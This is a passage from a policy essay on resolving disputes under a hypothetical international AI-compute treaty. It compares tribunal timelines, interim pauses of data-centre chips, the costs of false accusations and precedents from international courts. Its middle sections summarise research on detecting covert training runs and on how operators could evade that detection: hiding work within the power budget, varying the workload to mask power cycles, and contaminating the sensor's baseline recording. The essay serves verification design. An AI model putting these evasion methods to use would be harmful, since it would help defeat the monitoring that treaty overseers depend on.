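| International Court of Justice, provisional measures | An order to stop | 1 day (LaGrand, 1999); 18 days (Ukraine against Russia, 2022); 10 weeks (the Gambia against Myanmar, 2019–20) | 7% complete in the fastest case, otherwise finished | 69% complete in the fastest case, otherwise finished |
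| Law of the sea tribunal, release of a detained ship | An equally fast order, if an AI tribunal copied the procedure | 3 to 5 weeks | Finished | Finished |
| Conciliation | A report that B may reject | 12 months from the commission's formation | Finished | Finished |
| World Trade Organization panel | A ruling, before any appeal | About 11 months on paper; two and a half years in the Russian transit case | Finished | Finished |

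A could not count on getting an order as quickly as in LaGrand. The judges in that case knew the execution date, and nobody disputed that Arizona intended to carry it out. Here B denies that any training run exists, so the Court would want to hear B first. Even the 18 days the Court took in Ukraine's case would be too long for the smaller site.

The law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg can rule quickly on detained ships because it decides only a narrow question. When a coastal state detains a foreign ship, for instance over illegal fishing, the ship's home state can ask the tribunal to order its release in return for a reasonable bond. The tribunal's rules call for a hearing within 15 days and a judgment within 14 days after that. The tribunal leaves the fishing charge to the national courts. An AI tribunal could similarly decide first whether the chips must stop running for now, and decide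 later whether there was a breach.

Chemical inspectors can enter a declared plant much faster than an undeclared one. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the host must bring them to a declared plant within 24 hours of their arrival in the country, and the briefing there may last at most three hours. For an undeclared site, the host has 36 hours to transport the team and can then spend up to 72 hours negotiating the perimeter. A data centre's boundary is usually easy to identify, so an AI agreement could drop most of those 72 hours, but B's judge might need some of that time to consider the warrant.

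These bodies would also treat the missing warrant differently. If B had a council seat, it could block the inspection. Conciliators might suggest that the company hand over chip records while the inspectors wait outside. An international court would probably reject the missing warrant as an excuse, but it would still have to find out what the chips were doing.

A trade panel would have a different problem, because World Trade Organization rulings normally require the loser to change its future conduct but provide no remedy for past harm. By the time a panel ruled, B could truthfully say that the run had stopped, and B would keep the model. A faster panel with the same remedy would do little better against the 20,000-chip site.

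### Stopping the chips while the dispute runs

If the chips keep running during the dispute, B gains from every delay. Under the chemical treaty, monitoring at a plant's gates may not unreasonably hamper its normal operation. That is sensible for a chemical plant, where stopping production could be expensive or dangerous, but under the same rule a data centre could complete an illegal run with inspectors standing outside.

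An automatic pause, like the one suggested for conciliation, would give B a reason to settle quickly but let A gain from delay. The draft by Scher and colleagues already has a similar rule for monitored sites. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance about what chips are doing, their owner must switch them off and inspectors must check that they stay off. But a council member could veto the decision, so B could keep its chips running if it had a council seat.

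A pause would be harder to abuse if it were short. For example, an official on duty could check within a few hours whether A's evidence was credible and, if it was, order B's chips switched off for three days. Neutral experts could extend the pause only if B had failed to cooperate. A would then gain nothing by delaying, and B could get its chips switched back on by cooperating.

An inspector might be able to hinder training without shutting the chips down. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, at least with the methods of 2025, so the inspector could slow the connections between them. If B was telling the truth, its customers would notice little. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider such limits promising and probably feasible with existing technology, but they warn of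 numerous drawbacks. Developers are also learning to train models across several sites with less communication, which would weaken the method.

None of this helps if the run has already finished. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes and could be copied out of the building in about half a minute over a 25-gigabit-per-second connection. The order would therefore have to cover the network as well as the chips, and forbid B's company from copying or releasing any model trained there until the case was over.

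### The cost of a false accusation

A pause does less damage to a company that is training a model in breach of the agreement than to one that is really using its chips to serve customers. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a paused run can resume later, and the main loss is time. Customers would lose their service at once.

The idle hardware is the easiest loss to estimate. At the price Scher and colleagues give, 20,000 H100s would cost about $625 million. If they last four years, a ten-day pause wastes about $4.3 million of their value. Lost sales could be much larger, and the company might also fall behind competitors.

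The members could cover the cost of honest mistakes from a common fund and charge the accuser only when neutral experts found that it had no reasonable basis for the complaint. If accusers paid for every mistake, small countries would rarely dare to complain, and if nobody paid, a rich rival could accuse B every month.

A country can make an honest mistake about whether another is complying with a treaty when it must estimate the limited quantity from a distance. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, based on readings from earthquake sensors. Many seismologists thought the official method overestimated the size of Soviet tests, because the United States had calibrated it largely on explosions in Nevada, where the rock absorbs more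 of the shock than the rock at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site, and a new protocol in 1990 provided for on-site measurements.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would make overestimating a training run more dangerous. It presumes that unauthorised AI development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, and that aim is one of the grounds for Protective Actions. A government that made this error could therefore believe it had a legal basis for bombing the data centre.

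### What the power meter could show

A could learn something from the site's electricity use, because every operation consumes energy. But an operation uses less energy in a simpler number format or at a lower voltage, and the company controls both. It could run its declared work very efficiently and use the energy it saved for hidden training, so the total would still look normal.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work an operator could hide this way, using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's full capacity for its declared work. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format. They also found a specific schedule that would hide at least 41 per cent.

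That is almost exactly the run A is worried about. Over 14.5 days, 2,000 chips running at full capacity could perform 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and 41 per cent of that is just over 10²⁴. If the A100 results apply to B's chips, the total on the power meter could not prove that B had stayed under the cap.

The limit is much tighter if the verifier can rerun the declared work under the same conditions and the operator accepts further restrictions. In the strictest case that Kimpson and colleagues examined, the operator could hide only 5.9 per cent of capacity. At that rate, the smaller site would need about 98 days to complete a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the larger one would need about ten.

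The pattern of a site's power use may reveal more than the total. In large training runs, the chips typically calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated using a meter at a data centre's power supply to detect this cycle. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five-minute samples, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

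An operator could make the cycle harder to detect by varying the amount of work widely from step to step. The most effective version hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute samples, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the computation needed for an equally good model by 93 to 267 per cent. A 35-hour run would then take 67 to 127 hours, and in the slower cases chemical-style inspectors could arrive before it ended. These results come from simulated power data, and other machines with a similar cycle can cause false alarms.

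Even a good detector would produce many false accusations if governments used it everywhere. The day-long test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, so running it every day at 1,000 data centres would wrongly flag one site a day on average. Real violations would presumably be far rarer. An alarm would therefore be a good reason to ask B for its records, but not enough by itself to justify switching off B's chips.

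A sensor on the chip's power cable can work faster. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of an Nvidia H200 while it did permitted work, then looked for departures from that pattern. The method detected all 188 episodes of training mixed with ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used a single chip and a small model.

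The system's weak point is the first recording, which sets the alarm level. In this test, it covered about 28 minutes of permitted work. When Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to the recording, the system completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would need to supervise the recording when B declared the site, because they could hardly make a reliable one after B had been accused.

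### What logs and reruns could show

Chip logs could support B's account in detail. In one method, a developer saves regular snapshots of a model and a record of its training data so that inspectors can replay parts of the training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this method as still needing research and development. It would also be better suited to a dispute in which B admitted the training but claimed that it had stayed under the cap. In this case, B has to show that no training took place.

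To do that, B could prove that its customers kept the chips busy. Inspectors would choose some of the logged requests at random, run them on the same model and compare the answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that modern software can reproduce the results exactly, which until recently looked difficult because tiny rounding differences can change an AI system's output. The inspectors would need to know a few details, such as how many requests the chips handled together, and recording these adds almost no overhead.

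A perfect match would still prove only that the chips did the declared work, and they might have done other work as well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests several signs of undeclared work, such as declared work that ran more slowly than it should have or used too much power. Inspectors can rerun the requests to measure the normal time and energy for comparison.

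B could also have left some traffic out of its logs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a digital fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a cluster. If B later produced a false log, it would not match the recorded fingerprints. But the device is only a schematic design, and nobody could install it in time for a dispute today.

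As of late 2026, reruns of declared work seem closest to practical use, while the power methods have worked only in simulations or on small numbers of chips. All of them need access or equipment installed beforehand. If a secret building had no meters or logs, A would have to rely on satellites, purchase records and informants until somebody got inside.

### How judges have handled technical disputes

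Judges at the International Court of Justice have had to rule on river chemistry and whale biology without special training in either. In 2006 Argentina sued Uruguay over pulp mills on the river between them. It asked the Court to stop construction, but the judges refused by 14 votes to 1 because Argentina had not shown an imminent threat of irreparable damage. The judgment came in April 2010, more than two years after one of the mills opened in November 2007.

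The two governments submitted huge amounts of conflicting data on pollution. Some of their scientists addressed the Court as members of the legal teams, so the other side could not cross-examine them. The judges said these scientists should have appeared as experts or witnesses. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform and consult Argentina, but that Argentina had not proved its pollution claims. Two dissenting judges, Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma, said the Court should have appointed its own experts.

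The judges also held that a precautionary approach did not shift the burden of proof to Uruguay. Under that rule, A would have to prove that B was training a model, even though B held nearly all the evidence.

The 2014 whaling case went better. Scientists for both sides gave evidence and answered questions from the opposing lawyers. Japan's own expert acknowledged that Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they chose the number of whales to kill. The judges tested the whaling programme against its stated aims, which let them avoid ruling on what makes good science. In B's case, judges could similarly ask whether the data centre's customers needed 20,000 chips.

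The Court has since appointed its own experts, in 2016 to examine a disputed coastline and in 2020 to help assess war damage in the Congo. It could also appoint experts to examine a data centre, but choosing them and waiting for their report would add months unless a list of experts had been drawn up beforehand.

### Evidence too secret to show the other side

In October 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. Britain sued Albania but could not prove directly who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when another state's control of its territory prevents it from getting direct proof, but the inferences must leave no room for reasonable doubt. The Court had sent naval officers from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands to the coast, and they concluded that Albanian lookouts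 would have seen anyone laying the mines. The judges ruled that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned the ships.

A could use this precedent if B kept inspectors out. Purchase records for 20,000 chips, satellite images of the cooling equipment and an unusual pattern of power use might together be convincing, even if A had never seen the computers.

The same case also helps governments keep secrets. The Court asked Britain for the naval orders behind one passage by its ships. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and the judges did not hold the refusal against it. In 2007, when Bosnia wanted uncensored minutes from the joint defence council of Serbia and Montenegro, the Court declined to demand them. B could therefore withhold its chip logs as military secrets without automatically losing the case.

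World Trade Organization judges have worked out more detailed rules. In the dispute over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, the panels let approved people read the most sensitive business documents in locked rooms, on computers with no network connection. The published rulings left out the secret figures. The organization's judges also held in 1999 that a panel may draw conclusions against a government that refuses to provide information.

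But these rules protect secrets from the public and competitors. Lawyers for the other government can still read the documents, and a trade panel may not communicate privately with one side. The agreement on trade in goods also lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure would harm its essential security interests. This system would do little to help an intelligence service hide its source from B.

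Under rules from 2015, the EU's General Court can in exceptional cases rely on security material that one side has not seen. In a dispute between rival governments, B would find this hard to accept, because it would have to trust the judges to test accusations it could not answer. B could ask for a security-cleared lawyer to challenge the material on its behalf, but A would probably object to anyone B trusted.

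The problem is smaller if secret intelligence is used only to obtain an inspection. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency showed its board American satellite photographs of two suspected North Korean sites in a closed meeting, and the board called on North Korea to admit inspectors. If North Korea had admitted them, they could have taken their own samples, and the agency would not have had to base its case on American photographs. A could similarly show its evidence to a few neutral officials, who would decide only whether to inspect. Any finding against B would then have to be based on logs, measurements and reruns that B could examine.

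The source of evidence from an informant inside B's company would need more protection than the source of satellite evidence. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but also to pass everything it learns to the United States and China. If an American engineer reported an American company, the two rules would conflict. The drafters should state that protecting informants takes priority.

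### Experts who find facts and leave the law to others

A standing panel of chip engineers could start work within hours, and the agreement's members could check the engineers' qualifications and security clearances in advance. The panel would answer only factual questions, such as how many operations the chips had performed and whether any of those operations had changed a model's parameters. A council or court would decide questions about the warrant and the meaning of the cap.

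The experts' answer would settle many disputes. If they found that the chips had only run an existing model, A would have no case. If the dispute was about whether later training counts, both governments would at least start from the same figures.

The chemical treaty allows something similar. Under its Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the Director-General can assemble experts, at the council's request, to study the available information about a suspicion and submit a factual report. An AI panel would have to begin on the first day, whereas these experts are assembled only after the accused state has had ten days to explain itself and the accuser has found the explanation inadequate.

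The old nuclear treaties used both experts and diplomats to settle disputes. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the compliance commission under the START I treaty included military officials and technical specialists, met in confidence and settled its disputes successfully. But it decided by consensus, so either country could block a finding it didn't like. A panel of neutral engineers could report against a country without that country's approval.

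If experts may only establish what happened, their report can leave out who was responsible. The International Peace Institute noted that the chemical weapons organisation's fact-finding mission in Syria had no mandate to say who was responsible for an attack. A separate team later found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law reported in *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the organisation's council took up that finding in July 2020, more than three years after the attacks. A data centre's owner is easier to identify than a pilot, but B could still blame a customer who had rented the chips. The panel should therefore have the power to say who ordered a run.

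Governments can also disagree about whether a question is technical. The Indus treaty between India and Pakistan sends some questions about dams to a neutral engineer and others to a court of arbitration. In a 2016 dispute over two power stations, India asked for the engineer and Pakistan asked for the court. In 2022 the World Bank appointed both. India boycotted the court but took part in the engineer's proceedings until it suspended its participation in the treaty in 2025. This suggests that a powerful country may accept an engineer more readily than a judge. It also suggests that an AI agreement should let the technical panel start first and rule on its own mandate.

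An uncertain report would be the hardest to use. Suppose the engineers estimated that B's chips had performed between 0.8 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in training. Whichever side bore the burden of proof would lose. The agreement could instead spare B any penalty for an unproven breach, but require it to accept inspectors and keep the new model sealed until better evidence settled the figure.
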